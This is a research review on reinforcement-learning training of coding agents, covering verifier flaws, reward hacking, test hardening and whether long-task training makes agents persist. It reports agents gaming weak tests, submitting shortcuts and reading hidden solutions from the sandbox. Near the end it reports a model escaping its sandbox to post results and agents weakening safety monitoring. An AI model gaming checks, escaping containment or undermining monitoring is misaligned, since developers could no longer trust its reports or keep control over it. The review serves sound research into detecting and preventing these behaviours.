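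A long task with a pass-or-fail reward resembles the case where the model almost never succeeds. If every honest attempt fails and one incomplete attempt passes, GRPO gives all the positive advantage to the incomplete one. Even on Zhang's short exercises, in 12–14% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows, both in theory and in training, that when a verifier always makes the same errors, reward can keep rising while correctness falls.

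### What carries over to new tasks

A flaw in one training environment matters more if the agent applies what it learned there to other tasks. In *Steering RL Training*, the evaluation problems used different names for the function that ran the tests, so the model hadn't learned to hack just by memorizing one name. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking learned during training also appeared on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and at lower rates on harder LeetCode problems. The lower rates may mean only that the hacks are harder to carry out there.

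EleutherAI tested transfer using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Training made only GPT-OSS much more likely to use exploits unprompted. It did so in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

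The effects may extend beyond coding. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in its production coding environments could become more broadly misaligned, behaving harmfully or deceptively outside the original tasks. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic prevented this spread with training prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable. This suggests the wider effect depends partly on whether the model treats its behaviour as cheating. Zhang notes that faulty programs that pass weak tests usually look like honest attempts, so the result may not apply to them.

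### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject finished work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
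|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functionality that the instruction doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the instruction. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three issues. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

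OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, were also broken. For 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, reviewing engineers most often said the fault was that the tests checked too little. The same benchmark can therefore reject complete work on one task and accept incomplete work on another.

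In training, a test that rejects correct work can penalize an agent for finishing the task. Suppose a test expects a name that the task doesn't give. If one attempt in a group happens to use that name, it gets a positive advantage, and equally good attempts with other names get negative ones. A model that remembers the original project is more likely to choose the right name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter it remembered from a later release of the software. Tests that check for features the task doesn't mention may also encourage agents to add things nobody requested.

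Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged. They repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. On the repaired tasks, the untrained model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, and on one task a single added sentence raised its passes from none to seven. These gains came from telling the model what the tests expected, not from any improvement in its programming or persistence.

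Developers can't remove these faults by dropping every task the model never solves, because the model sometimes solves faulty tasks. During training on the original tasks, about a fifth of the groups that produced any training signal came from such tasks. In this study, training on audited tasks helped measurably, but adding tests to reject wrong solutions had no measurable benefit. The added tests were a much less complete fix than the audit, so the comparison doesn't show that accepting wrong solutions is harmless.

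### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Even accurate tests leave out much of what developers mean by finished. A maintainer, who decides what goes into a software project, also has to consider whether other people can understand and change the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches that AI agents wrote for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches in the main analysis had all passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that their projects had accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

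The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before, so their decisions were not consistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

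Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, and better tests could catch many of these. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as needless length or a failure to follow the project's conventions, which ordinary tests can't detect. A researcher at an AI company similarly told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some have better engineering trade-offs. A pass-or-fail reward gives those solutions the same score, so an agent gets no reward for cleaning up working code and risks breaking it.

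The results don't show that training on tests caused the poor code, and METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the maintainers didn't require the agents to supply tests for their changes, which made acceptance easier.

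METR's study also found a much lower rate of tests rejecting good work than OpenAI did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. OpenAI's figure comes from tasks chosen for their difficulty. Its engineers also looked for tests that would reject any functionally correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular patch was fit to merge. A patch that solved the issue but failed an unfair test would therefore not count as wrongly rejected in METR's study if it fell short of the maintainer's standard.

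The original human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A feature that takes an agent hours requires many more decisions about structure and naming that a maintainer would care about but a test would not check.

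## Building checks that unfinished work fails

Tests can't measure everything a maintainer cares about, but they can fail work that misses a stated requirement. Stricter tests can also reject more correct solutions, however, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, warns that wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting solutions both harm training.

### Listing requirements and matching them to tests

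Suppose the task is to write a command that merges two mailing lists into a third file. Each line of a list holds an email address and a name. The instruction sets five requirements, and each needs at least one test that an unfinished program would fail.

| Requirement | Test | Unfinished program that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Each address appears once | Merge lists that share some addresses | Joins the two files end to end |
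| Capital letters in addresses don't matter | Give the same address in different capitals | Compares the exact text |
| The second list's name wins | Give one address two different names | Keeps the first name it finds |
| A list may be empty | Merge an empty list with a full one | Crashes when a file has no lines |
| The original lists stay unchanged | Compare them before and after | Writes the result over the first list |

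These tests run the command and inspect the files, so they accept any internal design. They also ignore anything the instruction doesn't specify, such as line order and capitalization in the output. The verifier sorts the lines and converts the addresses to lower case before comparing them.

Testing each requirement separately can miss bugs that appear only when requirements apply together, as SpecBench found in larger programs. For example, a program could first remove exact duplicates, keeping the newer name, and then remove addresses that differ only in capitals, keeping whichever came first. It could pass all five tests and still keep the old name when the lists contain "ana@example.org" and "Ana@example.org". A sixth test in which both the capitals and the names differ would catch this.

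### Beam's judge and TerminalHorizon's rule

Reflection uses a model to do this matching for the software tasks that trained Beam. Its *verifier-strength judge* is an agent that first sees only the instruction and the starting repository, and lists each requirement that a test could check separately. It then looks at the hidden tests and the reference solution, maps each requirement to a part of the verifier, and checks whether breaking the requirement would cause a failure. Finally, it writes incomplete or incorrect solutions and tries to get them past the tests.

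Writing the list first matters because someone who has already read the tests can easily mistake what they cover for what the task requires. A reviewer who starts from four mailing-list tests may never notice that none of them checks the original files.

The judge may use only wrong solutions that an agent could find without seeing the hidden tests. Otherwise almost every suite would fail the review, because a program that stores the expected answers can pass any fixed set of tests.

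Reflection discards tasks that fail this review. Beam's benchmark scores rose during training, but the training tasks had also passed many other filters, so the scores don't show how much the judge contributed.

The judge looks for requirements without tests. In TerminalHorizon, the rule that Zou and colleagues set for scoring prevents the opposite fault, tests without requirements:

requirements the verifier checks ⊆ requirements the agent can discover

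The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. An agent can discover a requirement from the instruction or from evidence in the environment, such as documentation or a tool's output. For the mailing lists, the verifier must not require sorted output unless, for example, the project's documentation says that all its files are sorted.

This rule makes a verifier fair but doesn't make it strong, since a verifier that checks nothing also satisfies it. A good verifier must also check every discoverable requirement.

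### Testing the tests with wrong programs

*Mutation testing* measures how well a suite catches mistakes. A program or a model makes many slightly wrong copies of a working solution, called mutants, and runs the tests on each:

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants tried

If a suite catches 30 of 40 mutants, its score is 75%. This is a rough estimate of *c*, the chance that the tests catch a missing behaviour. It can be too low because some mutants still meet every requirement. For example, a mutant of the mailing-list program that reverses the order of the lines is still correct, so a test that rejected it would be too strict.

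*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't reach. It then had a model write mutants, which are plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to expose them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of those rejections may be unfair if the new tests are too strict.

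Training with mutants can also teach an agent to check its own work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes an agent that writes both a fix and a test for it. In one example, an adversary makes eight subtly wrong versions of the fix, and the agent gets credit for each one its test catches. Crashes don't count, because the test has to detect the wrong behaviour itself. A test that only checks that the reported error is gone catches at most one of the eight. Removing the mutants from training lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 4.9 points. *MIST-RL* (2026) uses mutation testing to train a model that only writes tests. The model's test suites are much shorter than those of an earlier test-writing model, so they take less compute to run after every attempt.

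Most mutants are finished programs with a small mistake added, but an agent that stops early may leave out a whole feature. To test whether the verifier catches such omissions, a developer can run it on copies of the reference solution that each lack one feature, or on half-finished code saved from real attempts.

### Repairing weak and unfair tests

Liu and colleagues measured how many faults the do-nothing and reference-solution checks miss. For Arctic-SWE, they collected 17,861 public tasks that had passed both. A model then wrote alternative patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 30.0% of the tasks, a plausible wrong patch earned the full reward, and on another 17.6% the tests were too strict. In one task, an image library was supposed to invert black-and-white pictures. The test that decided the reward called the inversion function but ignored its result, so code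 that returned the picture unchanged passed.

The model then tried to repair the 5,351 loose suites. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour, and could not depend on private functions or the reference solution's exact wording. The model strengthened 91.7% of these suites, typically by adding about 30 lines of test code.

One of these tasks was to let doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code samples in documentation, process whole folders. A wrong solution passed all 49 tests even though it handled only the two file types in the issue's example and ignored the user's settings. One of the new tests selects a different file type and excludes one of those two. The wrong solution fails this test, but any implementation that follows the settings can pass it.

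Every strengthened suite had to reject the original code and accept the reference solution. Meeting both requirements doesn't prove that a suite rejects the shortcuts the old one allowed. Liu and colleagues later added a direct check, in which a shortcut must pass the old tests and fail the new ones, but they ran it on only 20 tasks.

Tests that require more than the task states need to be loosened. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a model loosened such tests, and 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests then passed. When the model loosened tests that the judges had not flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed only those tests also passed. Some of the 61% may therefore be wrong, so a repaired test suite needs to be checked against wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

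When Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, they usually repaired the instruction instead. They counted a test as unfair only if it rejected a reasonable alternative solution that a model had written. A repaired task had to pass another audit without revealing the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged test conditions without seeing the audit's verdicts, and agreed that 33 required something the agent couldn't have known.

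A model that repairs a verifier can get rid of a problem by weakening the verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore uses a reviewer that blocks any change that removes a check on behaviour without adding an equally strong replacement. The reviewer also blocks empty checks and tolerances narrower than the task's definition of correct. It allows changes that let more legitimate solutions pass.

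### SWE-Marathon's layers

Desai and colleagues combine several kinds of check because no single kind covers a whole product. The C compiler and the Java language server have to match the output of existing programs. Other tasks add a performance gate, which counts only if the output is correct. In one, the agent speeds up code for a simulated processor. The code must match a reference on random inputs and then finish in under 1,250 clock cycles. Another task, porting a robotics model from JAX to PyTorch, has a graded score:

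score = exp(1 − new time / baseline time) if the output is correct, otherwise 0

Matching the baseline time scores 1, halving it scores 1.65, and doubling it scores 0.37. The agent can't raise its score by sacrificing correctness for speed.

Integrity audits check that the agent did the intended work. The verifier can confirm that test files and build tools are unchanged, use fresh inputs so that stored answers fail, and look for calls to software the agent was supposed to replace.

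For copies of products such as Slack and Excel, a model also uses the application in a browser and records what happens, and a separate judge scores the evidence. One Slack copy passed all its backend tests, but the browser agent found that users couldn't get past the registration window. The final reward is the lower of the test and browser scores. If this copy scored 1 on the tests and 0 in the browser, its reward would be 0, whereas an average would give it 0.5.

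Most tasks include visible tests as well as hidden ones. Desai and colleagues argue that without visible tests, the instructions might have to spell out details that engineers normally learn from running tests. Visible tests show an agent what remains to be done, but the agent may stop once they pass. Hidden tests can guard against this by checking the same requirements with new inputs and combinations. Hidden tests that add new requirements break Zou and colleagues' rule.

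### What the audit of 1,300 attempts found

Before release, Desai and colleagues blocked 12 ways to cheat that agents had found. After the main test, a model judge read the full record of all 1,300 attempts, along with the submitted files and the verifier's output. It gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the code and commands did rather than on the agent's claims. Attempts scoring 0.3 or more counted as trying a shortcut, and those scoring 0.85 or more counted as submitting one.

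By this measure, agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned a reward. GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts most often, in 26.0% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% and MiniMax M2.7 never did. Shortcut attempts used 5–45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

NIST, the US standards agency, likewise judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule. By that standard, the audit probably undercounts cheating, because it can find only shortcuts that leave a trace in the record or set off one of the verifier's alarms. An agent that fits its program to the visible tests may do neither. Desai and colleagues therefore call the rates lower bounds. That label assumes the judge didn't flag honest work, and they checked each attempt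 only once.

Finding zero successful shortcuts also doesn't prove that the checks are complete. The judge could identify one only by catching something the verifier had missed, and the judge also relied on the verifier's output. A shortcut that both missed would count as an honest success. Even with a perfect judge, zero successful shortcuts in 132 independent tries would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

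A benchmark could tolerate a shortcut that works once in a thousand attempts, but an agent in training may find it and learn to use it more often. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the sandbox still contained later versions of the project, including the solution. The share of attempts in which the agent looked beyond the starting version rose from about 5% after 10 updates to 99% after 200.

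### The cost of stricter checks

A longer list of requirements makes passes rarer even when every test is fair. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. It passes a task with 20 requirements 36% of the time and one with 60 requirements 4.6% of the time. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a failure falls from 97% to 31%, so an agent trained with GRPO learns from far fewer groups. Adding tests for the same requirement lowers the pass rate much less than adding requirements does, because a program that meets the requirement usually passes all its tests.

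Unfair tests accumulate just as flaky ones do, since each extra test is another chance to reject a correct solution.

Model judges have a similar problem. If a browser judge wrongly failed each of ten criteria 5% of the time, and a product had to meet all ten, a flawless product would pass only about 60% of the time. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, keeps this error out of its scores by using judges only to build the verifier, a program that then does the scoring without them. Panels of judges inspect patches, and people review the cases where a panel disagrees with the tests. These reviews led to new tests for incomplete repairs and to the replacement of checks that assumed a repair would have the same structure as the reference solution.

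Having a model write the verifier is also risky. *Veritas* (2026) compares harnesses for this job using a reliability score, where higher is better. On one set of command-line tasks, the same model's score ranged from −0.04 to 0.39 depending only on the harness. One harness scored low largely because it often failed to produce a verifier.

### Training on the same tasks with stronger tests

Three experiments in 2026 changed the tests while keeping the coding tasks the same.

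| Training tasks | Stronger tests | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,889 repository tasks, all with loose tests | Repaired suites for every task | 59.1% after 200 updates, against at most 55.5% through 350 updates with the old tests |
| 512 audited SWE-Gym tasks | Added tests for 143 tasks, which caught a quarter of wrong patches | −0.1 and +1.1 points on two benchmarks |
| 250 short Python exercises | About 100 tests per exercise in place of three | +0.2 points |

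Liu and colleagues found the large gain after choosing tasks with known faults and repairing all of them. Zhang and colleagues made only a partial fix, so their result doesn't contradict this. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons used a single run, while the other two experiments used repeated runs and showed no clear effect.

Part of the gain may have come from keeping tasks in training longer. Liu and colleagues' system dropped a task once all eight attempts passed. After 250 updates, it had dropped 40.9% of tasks when training with the old tests and 29.0% when training with the stronger ones. So besides rewarding wrong patches, the loose tests removed some tasks before the model could solve them.

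*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found a similar benefit outside coding. It trained models to follow instructions, with a model judging each answer against a checklist. Stronger judges produced better models even when the checklists stayed the same.

A developer who can't repair every suite can look for the worst ones before training, as Zhang did with the short exercises. That check needed only 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model, and its results correlated at 0.80 with how often training later rewarded failing programs.

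## Whether training on long tasks makes agents persist

A model that scores higher after training on long tasks may have become more persistent or just better at programming. Most published results don't show which, because they include scores but not when the agents stopped or what they left undone.

### What would count as evidence

A good test would compare the same model before and after training, in the same harness and with the same time limit, and record when each attempt ended and how much achievable work remained. Running time alone isn't enough to measure persistence, because greater ability can lengthen or shorten it. In the stopping model, a better programmer has a higher *q*, the chance that more work leads to a pass, so it has more reason to continue, but it may also finish sooner.

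Researchers could separate persistence from ability by making each version of the model continue whenever it submits with time left. Suppose the untrained model often submits early, but passes 30% of the time when made to continue. In that 30% of cases, it had stopped too soon on a task it could complete. If the trained model submits early less often, and both versions do equally well when made to continue, then training has changed persistence rather than ability.

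Researchers can also measure an agent's progress at each step. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved coding agents' changes after every step and ran the hidden tests on each saved version later, so the agents got no feedback during the attempt. The tests show whether an agent stopped before or after it first had a passing solution.

Step counts are a less informative measure of persistence because they can also rise when agents repeat work. *T1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for command-line agents, describes a training run in which the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30 because of a fault in the agents' memory. The harness was supposed to summarize the record of an attempt when it got too long, but 98.3% of the full summaries failed, leaving only a short fragment of the history. The agents then repeated work they had already done, and more of them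 ran out of time.

### How Marathoner learned

Zhang and colleagues set out to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work for many hours. They trained it in two stages on tasks built from pull requests. First, Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses. It passed 14,159 times in Claude Code, 13,583 times in Codex and 13,078 times in OpenClaw. The small model then learned to imitate these 40,820 successful attempts.

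The second stage trained the model with GRPO on 8,000 tasks, including the 3,000 joined ones, with eight attempts at each. Each task used one of the three harnesses, chosen at random, so that the model wouldn't depend on a particular one.

Both training stages could affect persistence. Every example in the first stage ends in success, often after hours of work, so the model could learn to work longer by copying Kimi K3. Comparing the original model with the final one therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning added.

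### The Later Stage Bonus Reward

Besides the usual reward of 1 for passing every test, Zhang and colleagues give an attempt 0.5 for valuable work in its second half:

reward = pass (1 or 0) + late bonus (0.5 or 0)

The model Qwen-3.8-Max decides whether an attempt gets the bonus. It divides the record of the attempt into phases, summarizes what the agent did in each, and judges from each summary whether the phase contained an exceptionally valuable step, such as fixing an important hidden bug or recovering from a serious failure. Routine coding, ordinary testing and minor fixes don't count, and the model is supposed to answer no if the evidence is unclear. The attempt gets the bonus if at least one phase in the second half qualifies.

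An attempt can earn the bonus without passing. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, but two earn the bonus. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These are the same advantages as when two attempts pass and six fail. The bonus therefore lets the model learn from tasks it can't yet do, but on those tasks the training signal comes entirely from the judge.

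If all eight attempts pass and two earn the bonus, the other six get −0.58 even though their solutions are correct. An agent that finds the main problem early and solves it quickly can therefore score lower than one that finds it late. This gives the agent an incentive to postpone useful work, or even to make a serious mistake that it can repair later. The judge is told not to reward a phase merely for being late, but this doesn't remove the incentive, because a postponed discovery is still valuable when the agent makes it.

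The bonus may also discourage final checks. If the halves are measured by time, a discovery three hours into a five-hour attempt falls in the second half. Two more hours of testing would put it in the first half, and the agent would lose its bonus unless the tests led to another important step.

The trained models scored highest on FrontierSWE with a bonus of 0.5 (26.4, compared with 24.7 for a bonus of 0.2 and 24.1 for 0.8). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest bonus led agents to neglect the final result in some attempts. Scores were also lower when the bonus period started after 30% (25.2) or 70% (24.9) of the attempt instead of halfway.

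### What Marathoner's results show

The model improved at both stages of training. All these scores come from the Claude Code harness.

| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE, 17 hard technical projects | 10.2 | 18.2 | 26.4 |
| NL2Repo, building whole repositories | 17.9 | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| SWE-Marathon, 20 long projects | 0 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
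| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 command-line tasks | 27.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 reported issues | 43.8 | 58.4 | 77.5 |

Imitation produced about half of the total gain on FrontierSWE and three quarters on Terminal-Bench. Reinforcement learning then raised every score. Its largest gain, 19.1 points, was on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks need only a small fix. Working for many hours can't explain much of that gain, so the model must also have become better at programming.

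Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain version of Marathoner with imitation and reinforcement learning but without their three main additions. They then tried each addition separately.

| Version | FrontierSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 22.7 | 51.3 |
| With joined tasks | 24.9 | 54.8 |
| With examples from several harnesses | 24.1 | 53.7 |
| With the late bonus | 24.6 | 54.4 |
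| With all three | 26.4 | 57.2 |

Ordinary training therefore accounts for 12.5 of the 16.2 points that the model gained on FrontierSWE. Joined tasks and the late bonus, the two additions meant to encourage sustained work, each added about two points when used alone. That difference is small on 17 tasks, and each version has only one reported score, so chance could explain some of it.

The final model worked for 3.56 hours on average on FrontierSWE, taking 426 steps, and for about 35 minutes on Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues give no running times for the original model or for the version trained only by imitation, so we can't tell whether training made the model work longer. The original model may have worked just as long and failed. Other agents averaged 11 hours on FrontierSWE when the benchmark came out in April, so 3.56 hours isn't unusually long, though running times also depend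 on how fast a model generates text.

### Stopping times in TerminalHorizon

Zou and colleagues recorded when Qwen3.5-27B stopped, before and after training. They trained it only to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which attempted each of their 1,535 connected tasks twice, and they kept 2,852 of those attempts as training data.

The training data included some failed attempts in which the agent had worked sensibly, but excluded attempts in which it mostly ignored feedback or repeated useless actions. In a sample of 100 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed half the time. If that rate held across all the tasks, nearly half of the training examples were failures, so the model was learning a way of working as well as correct solutions. The trained model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8% to 60.7%.

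Zou and colleagues then gave the original and trained models four research problems, with the same instructions and up to 12 hours for each. The agents couldn't see the hidden scores while they worked.

| Problem | Original model's time | Trained model's time | Original model's score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a warehouse robot's route | 11.42 hours | 12 hours | 14.63 | 39.72 |
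| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 1.12 hours | 12 hours | 27.41 | 48.15 |
| Playing the number game 2048 | 1.28 hours | 12 hours | 37.54 | 45.25 |
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 0.20 hours | 12 hours | 21.93 | 48.96 |

On the last problem, the agent had to combine noisy scans from several viewpoints into one reconstruction. The check it could run tested only the output format, so the agent had to find its own way to measure quality. The original model compared its reconstruction with a single scan, got an average score of 0.90 out of 1, called the result excellent and stopped after 12.1 minutes. But a reconstruction can match one scan well while missing surfaces visible only from other viewpoints.

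The trained model made a similar mistake at first and scored about 0.99 on its own measure. It then checked which scans its points came from and raised the possibility that the measure was just rewarding copies of one view. It left out one scan at a time to test how well the others covered the missing view. This exposed gaps, and the model changed its method to fill them.

This is a case study with one attempt per model, so the original model might not stop so early on another try. Stopping early also wasn't always the cause of a poor score. On the warehouse problem, the original model worked for 11.42 hours and found a solution that needed an average of 286 button presses, close to the trained model's final 281. But it later removed the feature that had made the solution so short and submitted one that needed 466.

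The trained model used the full 12 hours on every problem. That is reasonable when a score can keep rising, but it doesn't show whether the model would stop on a task with a clear end. The hidden tests scored only the final submissions, so they can't show how much of the model's lead came from the extra hours and how much from better methods.

### How examples and rewards affect recovery

Training a model to imitate examples can make it stop earlier or later, depending on how much of each example is used in training. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same roughly 59,400 completed attempts, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens respectively. Each copy then tried every Terminal-Bench task eight times. The copies succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times,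 in the same order.

On one task, the agent has to repair a program that fails to build, so it can succeed only by recovering from a failure. The copy trained on the shortest examples succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the copy trained on the longest succeeded in seven of eight. On a web-scraping task, the copy trained on the shortest examples noticed a bug but dismissed it as acceptable or worked on something else. A short cut-off removes the end of long examples, which may teach a model that agents usually submit after a short attempt.

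On the same web-scraping task, the copy trained on 8,000-token examples succeeded in all eight attempts, while the copy trained on the longest examples, at 16,000 tokens, succeeded in only five. In some failures, it had a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. These patterns are based on eight attempts at each of a few tasks. The copies trained on longer examples also saw more text in total, so they may have gained ability as well as persistence.

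For reinforcement learning, the most careful comparison comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They tested models before and after GRPO with the same limits on the number of turns. The trained models did better when they had plenty of turns, but their lead shrank under tight limits and sometimes reversed.

To find out why, they put both versions of a model in identical situations and had each choose its next action 16 times. They could score the actions reliably on two tasks: programming over several turns, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

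| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after an error, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was no better at choosing individual steps in general, but it was much better at recovering from mistakes. Its advantage appeared mainly late in an attempt. This partly explains why the training helped only when the model had enough turns to correct itself.

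An agent that can't recover from mistakes will gain little from extra hours. But these experiments measured what a model did when it continued, not whether it chose to continue. They also used short tasks, so the same improvement may not appear after several hours of work.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the turn limit during training. The resulting models did well under both tight and generous limits, and the quality of their individual steps declined less. Developers can therefore train an agent to persist without giving it a generous limit on every training attempt.

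### Longer attempts often do worse

Marathoner and TerminalHorizon both treat long attempts as a sign of progress. But when Desai and colleagues compared attempts at the same SWE-Marathon task, the attempts that used the most tokens passed slightly less often than those that used the fewest (8.3% vs. 11.3%). Each group had only about 260 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The gap in token use between successful and failed attempts varied by task. When agents ported a robotics model to PyTorch, successful attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones 9.0 million. When they searched for matches between biological networks, the medians were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million.

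Some of the extra tokens went to repeated work. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same attempt, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Terminus 2 summarized its record in 71 scored attempts, none of which passed, while 8.9% of the scored attempts without a summary passed.

Some attempts may have run long because the agent was already stuck, so these figures don't show that the agents should have stopped sooner. Claude Opus 5.5's designs for the same task improved when Cole and colleagues told it that it had more time. An agent can benefit from continuing even if long attempts fail more often than short ones.

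### Transfer to work without tests

Training on checkable tasks would be more valuable if it also made agents persist on work that no program can check. There is little evidence that it does, because researchers need a way to score the work and usually choose benchmarks that provide one. For example, all five of Marathoner's benchmarks check programs or command-line work.

Zou and colleagues found that training improved their model's performance on tasks outside the command line. The model completed 17.2% of the office-automation tasks in AutomationBench, up from 5.5% before training. On VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel, its success rate rose from 20.5% to 31.8%. The model also improved on customer-service tasks and maths problems.

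These gains show that the training taught more than command-line skills, but they are weak evidence about persistence. AutomationBench allowed at most 50 steps, fewer than in the average training example, so the model can't have improved there by working for hours. The problem of combining 3D scans is closer to work without tests, because the agent had no outside measure of quality and had to decide when the result was good enough. But this was only one attempt, and the hidden test still gave the agent a clear goal.

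AI companies' own statements don't fill this gap because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, companies rarely disclose how they trained their models to work for long periods. Zhang and colleagues list several examples of long work by finished models. Qwen-3.7-Max spent 35 hours speeding up low-level code and made over 1,000 tool calls, and Kimi K3 worked for more than 20 hours on GPU code and made it over 50% faster. These tasks also let the agent measure its own progress.

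OpenAI was more specific about its training in July 2026, when it reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts and that training them to remember led to a model that stayed aligned for longer. This training could help an agent on any long task, with or without tests, but it addresses forgetting instructions rather than stopping too early.

To test transfer directly, researchers would give the original and trained models the same long task with no automatic tests, such as writing a technical manual for a large program. They would record when each model marked the task as finished, and people who didn't know which model had written each manual would list what was missing.

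### Continuing for too long

Agents can also keep working after they first have a passing solution. In the main experiments by Cim and colleagues, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful attempt came after that point. The agents spent about half or more of these extra steps checking their work. Some checking is necessary, and later edits may fix faults that the hidden tests don't detect.

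In 1–8% of the attempts that reached a passing solution, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. The study tested only models that had finished training, so the results don't show what made them keep working.

Training an agent to continue can make it worse at stopping. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) studies agents that gather information by asking questions, and measures how often they ask when the task is unfinished and how often they stop when it is done. Every form of training it tested raised one rate and lowered the other. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the tasks are much shorter than a software project. Both rates would still be useful for testing coding agents.

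The harness can shift the same balance. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing problems to a human, the share that stopped within ten steps of having enough evidence to do so rose from 20.1% to 45.3%. But ten agents handed over tasks they could have recovered, and none of them left a solution.

Excess persistence is more serious when an agent tries to get past a restriction. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results publicly, whereas earlier models had given up on that step. In October 2026, ABC News reported on two other cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These accounts don't compare models trained with and without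 long tasks, so they can't show whether such training contributed to the behavior.
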